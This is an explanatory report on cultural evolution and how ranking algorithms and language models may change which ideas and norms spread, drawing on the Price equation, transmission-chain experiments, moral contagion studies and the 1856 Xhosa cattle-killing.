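# Cultural evolution of ideas under algorithmic filtering and AI generation

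## Ideas that are copied, changed and selected

Cultural evolution is the change over time in what people learn from one another, such as stories, recipes, words, techniques, beliefs and rules of conduct. Researchers in the field mostly follow Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that people acquire from others through teaching, imitation and other kinds of social learning, and that can affect their behaviour. On this view, a country's culture is all the information of this kind held in its people's heads, books and tools.

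For nearly all of history, only people noticed ideas, remembered them, retold them, and praised or punished those who acted on them. Two kinds of software now do part of this work. Ranking algorithms order posts, videos and search results for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do next. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, write, summarise and hold conversations. Some people fear that such software weakens a society's ability to resist changes in its norms that its members do not want. Testing that claim requires a fairly exact picture of how ideas spread without machines.

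A dozen households in one town might each make lentil soup differently, some with lemon, some with more chilli, one with a spoonful of coffee. Each recipe is a cultural variant, meaning one version of something people can learn from others, and the differences between the recipes are the variation. Transmission happens when a guest asks how to make the soup and then cooks it at home. If more guests ask for the lemon recipe than for the others, its share of the town's kitchens grows, which is selection. Selection can also depend on which recipes people keep. Home cooks learn many recipes and return to a few, so a recipe that people rarely learn but always keep cooking can become common.

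The guest seldom cooks exactly what she ate. She forgets the cumin and has no fresh coriander. A change made as a variant passes from one person to another is called a transformation. When guests make errors in different directions, the errors roughly cancel out. But if most guests leave out the coffee because it seems a strange thing to put in soup, the coffee version dies out, even if everyone who tasted it loved it and meant to copy it.

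### Three schools

The schools of cultural evolution differ mainly over how faithfully people copy. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Dawkins (1976) coined "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission modelled on the gene. His examples include tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots, which spread from brain to brain by imitation and compete for people's limited time and attention. He conceded that he was "on shaky ground" about copying, since a scientist who passes on an idea usually alters it. Boyd and Richerson's dual inheritance theory treats culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes, with its own rules. Learners may have many cultural parents, make mistakes, and tend to copy prestigious people or the majority. Dan Sperber's cultural attraction theory disputes that faithful copying is the normal case. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*,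 Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) give the example of a student who takes notes and corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking. Learners rebuild the ideas they meet from partial evidence and background knowledge. Because they share senses, habits and surroundings, they tend to rebuild them in similar ways, so their versions drift towards a common form, called an attractor, wherever they began.

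According to the history in Mesoudi's *Cultural Evolution* (2024), memetics became popular with the public but did not produce a lasting research programme. The other two schools are closer than their slogans suggest. Dual inheritance theory does not require individuals to copy each other accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1998 model by Joseph Henrich and Boyd in which people infer each other's ideas badly, yet a strong tendency to adopt the most common version keeps the population's mix of ideas nearly constant. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, report that researchers now generally accept both selection and attraction and argue about their relative weight. In their folktale example, tellers might hear several versions and choose the most memorable as their model, or they might hear any version and make it more memorable as they reconstruct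 it. Either process could result from the same content bias, a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others. Anyone who wanted to change the result would need to know which process was at work, because influencing what people choose to repeat is a different task from influencing how they repeat it.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a formula that separates these two routes. He devised it for genes, but it applies to any two sets of things in which members of the second descend from members of the first:

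change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait under study, measured for each original version, and w is that version's cultural fitness, the number of copies it leaves in the next round. The average of w over all the originals is w̄. Δz is the average difference in the trait between an original and its copies, and E means the average over the originals. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when versions with more of the trait leave more copies. The first term on the right is selection and the second is transformation.

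Suppose ten versions of a story about a quarrel circulate in a village, four of them harsh and six calm. Let z be 1 for a harsh version and 0 for a calm one, so that the mean of z is the harsh share, 40%. Villagers copy each harsh version three times and each calm version twice. That makes 12 harsh copies and 12 calm ones, so the harsh share is now 50%. In the equation, w̄, the mean number of copies per version, is 24/10, or 2.4. The covariance is 12/10 minus 2.4 × 0.4, or 0.24. Dividing this by 2.4 gives 0.10, which matches the rise of ten percentage points in the harsh share.

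If two of the 12 harsh copies come out calm in the retelling, the selection term stays at 0.10. The transformation term is −2/10 divided by 2.4, or about −0.083, and the harsh share ends at 10 out of 24, about 42%. If the villagers had softened three copies, the share would have fallen to 37.5%, below where it started, even though they still repeated harsh versions more often than calm ones.

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) illustrates this reversal with three simulations, each with 1,000 singers over 20 generations and five teachers per learner. The trait was a song's entropy, roughly how hard it is to predict the next note. In the first simulation, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and reproduced the songs without bias. In the second, they picked teachers at random but simplified the songs a little as they learned. In the third,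 they preferred teachers with complicated songs but failed to reproduce the surprising parts. Average entropy fell along almost the same curve in all three, though selection favoured simplicity in the first, was absent in the second and favoured complexity in the third. Likewise, if a record showed that public argument had grown harsher over ten years, we could not tell from it whether people prefer harsh arguments.

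Experiments can separate the effects of selection and transformation. Nettle compares a study in which the public chose among computer-generated tunes, so that only selection could operate, with one in which participants reproduced rhythms, so that only transformation could. Both the tunes and the rhythms moved towards features common in human music. He suspects that transformation accounts for much of the change in real culture. His main evidence comes from transmission chains, experiments in which each participant retells what the previous one produced. The changes in these chains are large and systematic, but each version has exactly one successor, which rules out selection. The chains therefore show that transformation alone can produce these patterns, but not how much it contributes when people can also choose what to pass on.

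The equation is true by definition and forecasts nothing, so critics have called it empty. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers that it is valuable because it gives a fully general definition of selection, which no particular model can do. A forecast needs an added assumption, such as that the rates in the village stay fixed. With copying at three to two and no softening, the harsh share then rises from 50% to 60% to 69% and on towards 100%. Softening one harsh copy in six every round, as villagers do in the case above, is enough to stop its climb at 50%.

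The value of w also depends on what one counts. Nettle imagines a populist policy that appeals at first hearing but fails under sustained argument. Its fitness is high if one counts first adoptions and low if one counts the people who still hold it after a debate. Its eventual spread depends on the ratio of reasoned conversations to sound-bites.

### Where machines enter

A ranking algorithm acts on w. If a feed shows the harsh versions more prominently, so that each leaves four copies while calm ones still leave two, the harsh share rises from 40% to 57% even though no one changes the story. The ranking formula determines which items are shown more prominently, and many formulas aim to increase engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as clicks, replies and time spent.

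A language model that summarises or rewrites a story affects Δz. In the earlier example of 12 harsh and 12 calm copies, softening half of the harsh ones would reduce the harsh share to 25%, while sharpening a quarter of the calm ones would raise it to about 63%. The theory gives no reason to expect one direction over the other, so the direction has to be measured.

Text that a model writes from scratch fits the Price equation less well. Gardner derives the equation by assigning every descendant to exactly one parent. If a model adds six new harsh stories to the 24 copies, the harsh share rises from 50% to 60%, and neither term accounts for those ten points. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, offer a wider equation that allows any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, including migration. One could enter machine-written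 stories there much as one would enter newcomers from another village. The equation would then account for the whole change, but the stories' ancestry would remain unclear. A model trained on hundreds of billions of words in a sense has an enormous number of parents, and Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark, which Nettle repeats, applies to it, that "if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all". Ancestry is also hard to assign in conversation. When two people revise an idea back and forth, neither is simply the ancestor of the other's view, and the same is true when someone works out an opinion over a long exchange with a chatbot.

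In *Machine culture*, the best-known overview of this subject, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that intelligent machines change variation, transmission and selection all at once. They use the title phrase for culture that machines mediate or generate. Their main example of variation is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in part with a move that, by its own estimate, a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. The quality of professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose abruptly. Players improved partly by adopting AlphaGo's moves and partly by making new moves that resembled neither AlphaGo's nor earlier human play.

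On transmission, they expect chatbots to make recorded knowledge easier to retrieve and pass on intact, but also to reproduce the biases of their training text and to work poorly in languages with little of it. They describe selection at several levels. Recommender systems filter what people see and suggest whom they might follow. People choose among machines and shape their behaviour by rating their answers in training. Humans and machines also compete as producers, for instance of poems. Recommenders add no variants themselves, but writers and video-makers produce more of what they expect the system to distribute, so a change in w soon alters the supply too.

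Brinkmann and colleagues rightly call their summary of likely effects "tentative conjectures". Their most closely measured example is Go, which is unusually easy to study because winning settles who plays better. That made it reasonable for the researchers to grade human moves with a relative of the program that had taught the players. Politeness, loyalty and honesty have no comparable measure. Later authors have kept the framework and made larger claims. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call AI "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture". Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that the more precisely such models measure a culture's current state, the worse they predict its future, because the same technology now takes part in the culture it measures.

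### Norms, drift and "unwanted" change

A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect it of them. Norms are cultural variants, like soups and stories, but because they depend on beliefs about other people, a norm can weaken when those beliefs change, even if nobody's own preferences do. Norms also affect whether other variants spread. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, points out that norms and taboos regulate which traits are acceptable in which setting. The same ripped jeans, for example, draw different reactions at a rock concert and at the Nobel Banquet. In the Price equation, a change in one norm can therefore change the fitness, w, of many other variants.

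Some change in norms is due to chance. Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, whose 1981 book gave the field a mathematical basis, called this cultural drift and, according to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, distinguished it from cultural selection. If ten villagers each repeat one of the ten stories, chosen at random, the share of harsh stories has about a 25% chance of staying at four in ten. It typically moves by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points among 1,000 villagers. These chance effects appear in the covariance term, and Gardner excludes them by using the expected number of copies of each version instead of the actual number.

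In the other kind of change, directed change, a bias in copying or retelling pushes the same way round after round, as in all three of Nettle's simulations. "Directed" does not imply that anyone intended the result, though societies do sometimes change a norm on purpose. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left in cars with the steering wheel also on the left, which made overtaking dangerous, so Sweden switched to driving on the right.

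Whether a change is unwanted is harder to determine, because "unwanted" can mean at least three things. Suppose that, over a few years, the staff of an office gradually start answering messages late every evening. The norm is unwanted in the simplest sense if they object to it now. It is unwanted in a second sense if they have stopped objecting but would reject it after considering how it arose and what they lose by it. It is unwanted in a third sense if it harms their welfare, for example through lost sleep, whatever they think of it. A norm can be unwanted in one sense but not another, since people often resent rules that are good for them and grow fond of habits that are not.

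From here on, this report uses "unwanted norm drift" to mean a lasting change in a society's norms that its members did not choose and would reject on reflection. The change can be random or directed, so "drift" has a broader meaning here than in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman. Surveys can record what people object to now, and health statistics can record some harms. It is harder to measure what people would reject on reflection, because that reflection mostly never happens and because the culture they would be judging has partly shaped their preferences.

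## Which ideas human minds remember and pass on

Before a story, habit or norm can spread from one person to another, the second person has to pay attention to it, remember it and be willing to pass it on. Often they must also accept it as true or right. An idea can succeed at one stage and fail at another. People read articles they would be embarrassed to post, and they repeat rumours they half disbelieve. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, credits Eriksson and Coultas with the first transmission chains that tested attention, memory and willingness to share separately. Disgusting stories did better than milder ones in all three. By contrast, when Stubbersfield and colleagues compared urban legends, people remembered social information better than information about survival, but they were no keener to read it or pass it on.

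In the Price equation, attention and willingness to share affect w, the number of copies a version leaves. Memory also affects w, because a forgotten story leaves no copies, and it produces many of the changes that make up Δz.

### Content biases and context biases

A cook who starts making lemon soup because she likes the taste has a content bias. If she makes it because most of her neighbours do, or because the best cook in town does, she has a context bias, a tendency to copy a practice based on who follows it or how many people do. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, note that mathematical modellers have mostly studied context biases, while anthropologists interested in psychology have mostly studied content biases. Copying other people makes sense when finding out for oneself is difficult or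 takes a lot of resources. But a learner who copies a successful person seldom knows which habits led to the success, and may copy useless ones too.

Conformist copying is a stronger tendency than simply going along with others. Suppose 60% of households make lemon soup and each newcomer copies one household at random. About 60% of newcomers then make lemon soup, and its share stays where it was. Conformist learners adopt the majority version more often than its share alone would lead them to. In Boyd and Richerson's standard model, each learner observes three people chosen at random, and the share p of a variant becomes p′ in the next round:

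p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

D is the strength of the conformist tendency. At D = 0 learners copy at random, and at D = 1 they always adopt the variant that most of their three models have. The factor 2p − 1 is positive when more than half the population has the variant and negative when less than half does, so common variants spread and rare ones decline.

Suppose 60% of an office's staff answer messages late in the evening, and D, the strength of conformity, is 0.5. A learner who sees two of three colleagues doing this copies them with probability 5/6, compared with 2/3 under random copying. After one round the share is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 62.4%, and it passes 90% in the eighth round. If the share started at 40%, it would fall to 37.6% after one round and keep falling. The formula has no term for whether the habit is good for anyone. Conformist copying protects whichever norm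 is already common. Because it depends on what learners observe, three unusually visible colleagues can mislead a newcomer about the whole office.

### What survives retelling

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the transmission chain and reported his results in *Remembering* (1932). Participants passed on texts by writing them down from memory. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, the texts became much shorter, lost most of their detail and moved closer to what the participants already knew. His English participants dropped the supernatural parts of Native American folk tales or replaced them with more familiar events.

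Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett's work is weaker evidence that memory is unreliable than textbooks often suggest. Bartlett chose exotic tales partly because he expected them to change, and his participants wrote alone instead of talking to an audience. He thought the conditions "very greatly favour abbreviation", and he had earlier observed that stories often persist almost word for word within a group. On their reading of his theory, people keep material that fits their existing knowledge well and reshape material that fits it badly. Passing material from person to person also affects recall. In *Bartlett revisited*, an experiment with word lists, recall held steady when one person repeated the list several times but declined markedly when the list passed from person to person.

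Later researchers used transmission chains to find out which content survives best. Mesoudi and Whiten report that accounts of men and women drift towards gender stereotypes. They also report that ideas that break a few everyday expectations, such as a ghost with ordinary human wishes who can walk through walls, survive better than wholly ordinary ones. Too many oddities, however, make a story harder to remember.

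In 2006, Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar tested whether people pass on social information better than other information. In each of two experiments, ten chains of four people passed on four kinds of text: gossip about intense relationships, everyday social dealings, one person acting alone, and the physical environment. In both experiments, more of the original statements survived from the gossip than from either kind of non-social text. In the second, everyday social information survived as well as gossip, so the researchers concluded that people favour social information in general.

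That broader conclusion is less secure than the result for gossip. Mesoudi's reanalysis with newer statistical methods (*mesoudi2006_reanalysis.R*) found that people in the second experiment recalled gossip more accurately than everyday social information. *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), a University of Edinburgh master's thesis that partly repeated the study, found that people recalled gossip far better than the ordinary social story, but found no clear difference between social and non-social stories. Surprise and high stakes may explain part of gossip's advantage, according to the thesis.

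### Remembering a story and choosing to share it

In a standard transmission chain, every participant must retell the story from memory, whereas people online can choose whether to share a post and don't need to remember it to do so. Acerbi tested both situations with the same material in preregistered experiments. He wrote three short stories, each in a neutral version and an "attractive" one that differed by a single detail. In one story, about a disease outbreak in a hospital, people caught the disease by touch in the neutral version, while in the disgusting version the likely source was contaminated faeces in the toilets. He used the other two stories to test negative and threatening details.

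In the first experiment, 1,080 British participants formed 360 chains of three, with 60 chains for each version of each story. Acerbi counted how many of a story's nine to eleven facts remained after each retelling. In the second experiment, he asked 1,200 other people whether they would share the stories. He asked half of them about sharing anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and the other half about sharing with friends on their favourite platform.

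| Added detail | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Advantage | Advantage | Advantage |
| Threatening | Advantage | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Disgusting | No clear effect | Slight disadvantage | No clear effect |

The negative detail raised the odds of sharing by 80 to 90%. Acerbi suggests that content biases may be stronger in retelling than in sharing, so talk on social media could be less biased towards lurid content than old-fashioned storytelling. His data support this only weakly. He used one story for each bias, and the two versions of the negative story differed more than the others. When he counted only the changed detail instead of the whole story, the disgusting detail did survive better, but the threatening one did not. His participants also posted nothing and saw both versions equally often. On a real network, a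 small advantage in sharing would put the favoured version in front of more people, who could then share it again.

The finding that people favor negative stories is better supported, though it too depends on whom the story is about. *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity* (Hess and Hagen, 2006) cites a study in which students were more willing to pass on bad news about strangers and professors, but good news about their friends.

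Acerbi's participants usually chose not to share. They agreed to share on 27% of occasions when anonymous and on 18% when the audience was their friends. One likely reason is that sharing something false or dull can damage a person's reputation. Another is a lack of relevance. *Perceived self and social relevance of content motivates news sharing across cultures* (Cosme, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people share news they see as relevant to themselves or to people they know. Both reasons concern the sharer's relations with other people, and a story can help or harm those relations whether or not it is memorable.

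### Moral-emotional words

The best-studied content on real networks is moral-emotional language, words such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion" that convey both a moral judgement and a feeling. William Brady and colleagues analysed 563,312 social media messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017). Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more sharing, a pattern they called moral contagion. The increase compounds in their model, so three such words would be associated with about 73% more sharing.

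Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, obtained the same results from the original data. But when they applied the method to six other collections of tweets, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two. To show how easily large datasets produce patterns, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. A higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and the count was a better predictor than moral-emotional words in five.

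Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, replied with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages, which found an increase of 15% per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12% (95% confidence interval 6 to 19%). These results make it unlikely that the first result was a fluke of three topics. They do not answer the objection about X, Y and Z, because the pooled result is still correlational.

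The size of the effect also depends heavily on how one measures moral content, so it is not yet well known. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the nine collections from both sides of the argument, using a language model instead of the usual word lists to identify moral content. Moral content then predicted more sharing in seven of the nine. For tweets about the MeToo movement, the word list had linked moral content to 9% less sharing, while the language model linked it to 92% more. Cheng and colleagues regard their results as support for moral contagion, but these figures are for moral content in general, with moral-emotional words held constant. The language model was also only slightly more accurate than the word lists at sorting moral from non-moral tweets (72% against 68 to 70%), yet using it reversed the MeToo result.

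How far moral-emotional language spreads also depends on the topic. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, it spread widely on Chinese social media when a dispute was about what individuals had done, but this effect weakened or reversed when the dispute was about how institutions govern.

Experiments give better evidence than retweet counts that wording causes people to share a message, because retweet counts also depend on whom the platform showed it to. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that moral-emotional wording affects what partisans say they would share. People who share such messages seem more committed to their own side, but also less open-minded and less worth talking to across the political divide.

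### Are people gullible?

Sharing a claim is different from believing it, and researchers disagree about how easily people come to believe things. One camp holds that threat, disgust and outrage make people easy to exploit. Missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm, so people who react too readily to warnings may do well on average and still be easy to frighten. Acerbi cites work by Fessler and colleagues, who found that people are biased towards accepting negative information. Curtis Puryear and colleagues found that signs of virality, combined with a threat, increase people's sense of danger and their outrage. Bloodletting, a harmful treatment that many societies practised, is a historical example. Miton and colleagues found that participants in transmission chains passed on a story about it more successfully than one about an alternative therapy.

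The other camp starts from an evolutionary argument. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reasons that people would have stopped listening to others if listening had regularly left them worse off, so he expects them to be vigilant about what they are told. People compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent and honest. Hess and Hagen's experiments on gossip are consistent with this. Participants believed gossip more when it came from several independent people, and less when the gossiper was competing with the person she talked about.

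In *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of his book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier also draws on history to argue that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. The magazine UnHerd reports two of his examples: Nazi propaganda did not win over most people, and believers in a flat earth keep that belief apart from the rest of their lives. Acerbi adds that fake news has limited circulation online, even though it is full of content that should attract people.

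A frightening rumour with a million shares is consistent with both the view that human minds are easily exploited and the view that they are vigilant, so share counts cannot show which is right. The two views predict different reactions when the same rumour comes from a source people distrust. If fear drives belief, people should accept it almost as readily as before, but if vigilance does, they should mostly dismiss it. Exploitable minds should also err mainly by accepting falsehoods, whereas vigilant ones should often reject truths from sources they have no reason to trust. Reducing people's exposure to false messages would help if minds are exploitable, but if they are vigilant, it would help more to give people good grounds for trusting accurate sources.

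People who sincerely believe in a danger should act on it, so their behaviour is another test of belief. In 2016, millions of people spread a rumour that prominent Democrats were running a child sex ring from the basement of a Washington pizzeria, according to Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* One man stormed the restaurant with an assault rifle, but if millions had believed the story the way they believe a fire alarm, we would expect many more people to have tried to rescue the children.

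The evidence supports Mercier on factual claims that would soon harm a believer if false, but it is weaker where mistakes do little harm. When two brands of toothpaste are nearly identical, a shopper loses nothing by letting an advertisement decide, but the advertiser may gain a lot. The *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict accepts that such responses are sensible but points out that they still leave people open to manipulation.

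Vigilance may also protect people less well against norms, which can spread without any false claim to catch. For example, a newcomer who notices that her colleagues answer messages at night has learned something true about the office. Moral reactions can also shift without a change of belief. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) confirmed an earlier finding that people condemn a falsehood less after seeing it repeatedly. People could therefore be hard to fool about facts and still come to tolerate conduct they once objected to.

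### What the filter does not select for

People remember and pass on ideas without directly testing whether they are true, or whether holding them will leave people better off in twenty years. Accuracy influences these choices indirectly, through substitutes such as a claim's fit with existing beliefs, the reputation of its source and the embarrassment of passing on something false. These substitutes are only as reliable as the beliefs and reputations behind them. For example, a physician who already thought that illness came from an excess of blood would have found bloodletting plausible.

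Welfare affects which ideas spread when people copy those who are visibly doing well, or give up a habit that hurts them soon enough for them to identify the cause. Neither response works against harms that are slow or that everyone shares. A patient who recovered after bloodletting could not know that she would have recovered sooner without it. If everyone in an office loses a little sleep to late messages, nobody there has a well-rested colleague to copy, so the comparison has to come from another office.

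## What has kept harmful ideas and norms in check

People do not choose what to remember and repeat by its long-run effects, so protection against harmful ideas has to come partly from elsewhere. Some comes from the harm itself, because an idea that ruins the people who hold it leaves fewer people to spread it. Some comes from competition with groups that have better customs, and some from members of a group who punish, object or refuse to go along. All these checks existed before machines, and none was reliable.

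### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a teenage girl among the Xhosa of what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, reported meeting two men who gave the names of people long dead. They told her that the whole nation would rise from the dead if the Xhosa slaughtered their cattle and stopped planting. According to *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987), about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed over the next thirteen months, killing some 400,000 cattle and destroying their corn. About 40,000 people starved, and at least as many left home in search of food. Xhosa resistance to colonial expansion collapsed after nearly eighty years, and the Cape government gave away most of the remaining land.

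Jan Kulveit, who writes about the risks of AI, argues in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that there is a limit to how much an idea can harm the community that holds it and still survive. The Xhosa prophecy destroyed the community that believed it, so nobody believes it today. He adds that harmful ideologies that last tend to direct the harm at outsiders.

Peires's account supports only part of this. Nongqawuse's prophecy did die out, but similar ones came before and after it. Nxele, a prophet of 1816–19, also told people to slaughter cattle of a certain colour and destroy their corn, and promised that the ancestors would return with new herds. Mlanjeni, who doctored the Xhosa armies in the war of 1850–53, demanded the sacrifice of yellow and dun cattle. The disaster ended Nongqawuse's ruinous instruction, but many of the beliefs that had made it plausible survived, and after 1857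 a mixture of Xhosa and Christian prophecy remained potent well into the twentieth century.

The hosts did not disappear either. One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Many people who had killed their cattle survived and gave up the prophecy because it had failed repeatedly. According to *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986), the dead were due to rise in mid-August 1856, and further disappointments followed in November, January, February and May. Each time, Nongqawuse and her uncle could blame the minority who had kept their cattle, because the new herds were supposed to rise only after all the old cattle were dead.

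The prophecy also reached people who had unusually little to lose by obeying it. A cattle disease called lungsickness had arrived by ship in 1853 and killed over 100,000 Xhosa cattle, and some owners lost nearly their whole herds. The Xhosa saw such a plague as a sign of moral pollution, so killing tainted animals made sense to them. The disease never reached the herds of Chief Anta's people, the only chiefdom to refuse entirely. Chief Feni held out even after the prophecy failed in 1856 and early 1857, but began slaughtering in April 1857, when his own cattle fell sick. Disease alone was not enough to make people obey, however. The Mfengu, allies of the Cape Colony, lost 90% or more of their cattle in places, and almost all of them ignored the prophecy.

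### The virulence trade-off

Kulveit takes his idea of a floor from the study of disease. Biologists once expected every pathogen to become harmless in time, since a dead host infects nobody. A later theory, the virulence–transmission trade-off, predicts that pathogens evolve towards an intermediate level of harm. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, express it through the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible:

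R₀ ~ β(δ) / (δ + γ(δ))

Here δ is virulence, measured as the extra death rate the infection causes, β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate. Both β and γ depend on δ. A pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host spreads more easily and takes longer to clear, but it also kills sooner.

If recovery stays at 0.1 per day, a mild strain with a virulence (δ) of 0.02 and a transmission rate (β) of 0.3 has an R₀ of 2.5. A harsher strain with a δ of 0.1 and a β of 0.6 has an R₀ of 3, and a deadlier one with a δ of 0.4 and a β of 0.8 has an R₀ of 1.6. The middle strain has the highest R₀ because extra virulence adds less and less transmission. If transmission rose in proportion to virulence, the deadliest strain would have the highest R₀.

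The evidence for this pattern in real diseases is mixed. Kun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the link between virulence and transmission had roughly the expected shape but was based on nine studies and was not statistically significant. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, are more confident, partly because, among viruses that have recently jumped from animals to people, the deadliest tend to spread less well. Neither team expects pathogens to become mild as a rule. Smallpox became deadlier over the centuries. The myxoma virus killed nearly every rabbit it infected when it reached Australia, and although it later became less lethal on average, very virulent strains still circulate.

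The two diseases in Kulveit's essay are poor examples of the theory. He writes that Covid-19 spread widely partly because it spared most of its hosts, while Ebola kills too many too quickly to spread as widely. But Kun and colleagues point out that death from Covid-19 does not shorten the infectious period, and that people can catch Ebola from corpses.

Ideas can escape the trade-off in the same two ways. A Xhosa household that killed its cattle in July could spend months urging its neighbours to do the same before hunger set in. A book can pass on a creed after everyone who lived by it has died. Dependence on hosts therefore mainly restrains ideas that harm their carriers before those carriers can persuade anyone else.

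Even then, most of the restraint may come from recovery rather than death. In the equation, a believer who drops a prophecy after seeing it fail adds to γ, and one who starves adds to δ. Nongqawuse's prophecy eventually had a high γ because it named dates, so its believers could see it fail. Followers of a norm that makes no prediction can't see it fail in this way.

The theory also assumes that a pathogen has no other host species, which is why Kulveit worries about ideas that could spread mainly among AI systems. The biology is again more complicated than his analogy. Visher and colleagues report that viruses from animals distantly related to us, especially bats, are often deadlier to people than viruses from other primates, but spread less easily between people.

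### Competition between groups

A custom can also disappear because the group that keeps it loses out to a group with a better one. In principle this could favour norms whose benefits are too slow or too widely shared for any individual to notice. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' records from New Guinea to estimate how often whole groups die out. According to Peter Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6 and 31.3% of clans went extinct in each 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. Typically a clan lost a war, and most of the people who carried its customs survived and scattered to relatives in other clans.

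Even at the median extinction rate, a good norm spreads slowly. Suppose 16.7% of the clans without a norm die out every generation, none of the clans with it do, and the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a factor of about 1.2 per generation. At that rate, the norm takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from one clan in ten to nine in ten. Few norms protect clans so well, so most would take longer.

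A bad norm was even more likely to survive if a whole language group shared it. As Turchin notes, New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which means whole language groups rarely died out, even if their clans often did.

Groups can also copy their successful neighbours, which is faster than selection through deaths but prone to the usual mistakes of copying. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* warns that traits can spread through social learning whether or not they are good for the people who hold them. The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that selection has much effect here. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Sterelny argues that people combine what they learn from many others and from their surroundings, so a custom has no clear line of descent on which selection could act.

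When natural selection does act on culture, it probably works better against harmful tools than against harmful social norms. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports that traits tied to the physical environment, such as technology, change more slowly than traits tied to social life, possibly because natural selection acts on them directly. For example, a badly built canoe can drown its builder, while an unkind marriage rule can last as long as its followers still have children.

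### Punishment supports good and bad norms alike

People in a group maintain norms by punishing those who break them. This often protects the group from harmful conduct, but Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that punishment can sustain almost any conduct.

Suppose a person loses c by following a norm and p by being punished for breaking it. Someone who considers only those losses will follow the norm whenever p is greater than c, whether the norm helps or harms the group. If answering messages late at night takes an hour of sleep from each member of an office, and being thought lazy would be worse, everyone answers, even if the messages achieve nothing.

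Punishing people who break a norm takes effort and may provoke revenge, so a person who follows the norm and leaves the punishing to others does better than one who does both. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, punishers may therefore increase at first but cannot become more than moderately common, even when punishing brings them some private benefit. In Boyd and Richerson's model, this problem goes away if people also punish those who fail to punish. Once enough people do this, the norm is stable, whatever behavior it requires.

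Enforcement of this kind helped spread the cattle-killing. Those who obeyed called themselves *amathamba*, "soft ones", which in Xhosa suggested people who put duty to others above their own interests. They called those who refused *amagogotya*, "hard ones", a word that also meant stingy or disloyal. Soga, a leading refuser, had long sold meat that custom expected him to share. A norm of generosity that had fed the hungry for generations now made keeping one's own herd look greedy. Relatives threatened waverers with spears, and Chief Kama, who opposed the slaughter, lost most of his followers to a nephew.

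### Hidden doubts and tipping points

The 85% obedience figure does not measure how many men believed. Peires calculated it from the fall in the male population of seven chiefdoms during 1857, as starving people left. Gxabagxaba, a wealthy councillor, said he would kill his cattle because his king wished it, not because he believed the prophets. Makinana, a chief's son, doubted the prophecies but stood by his father, who believed them.

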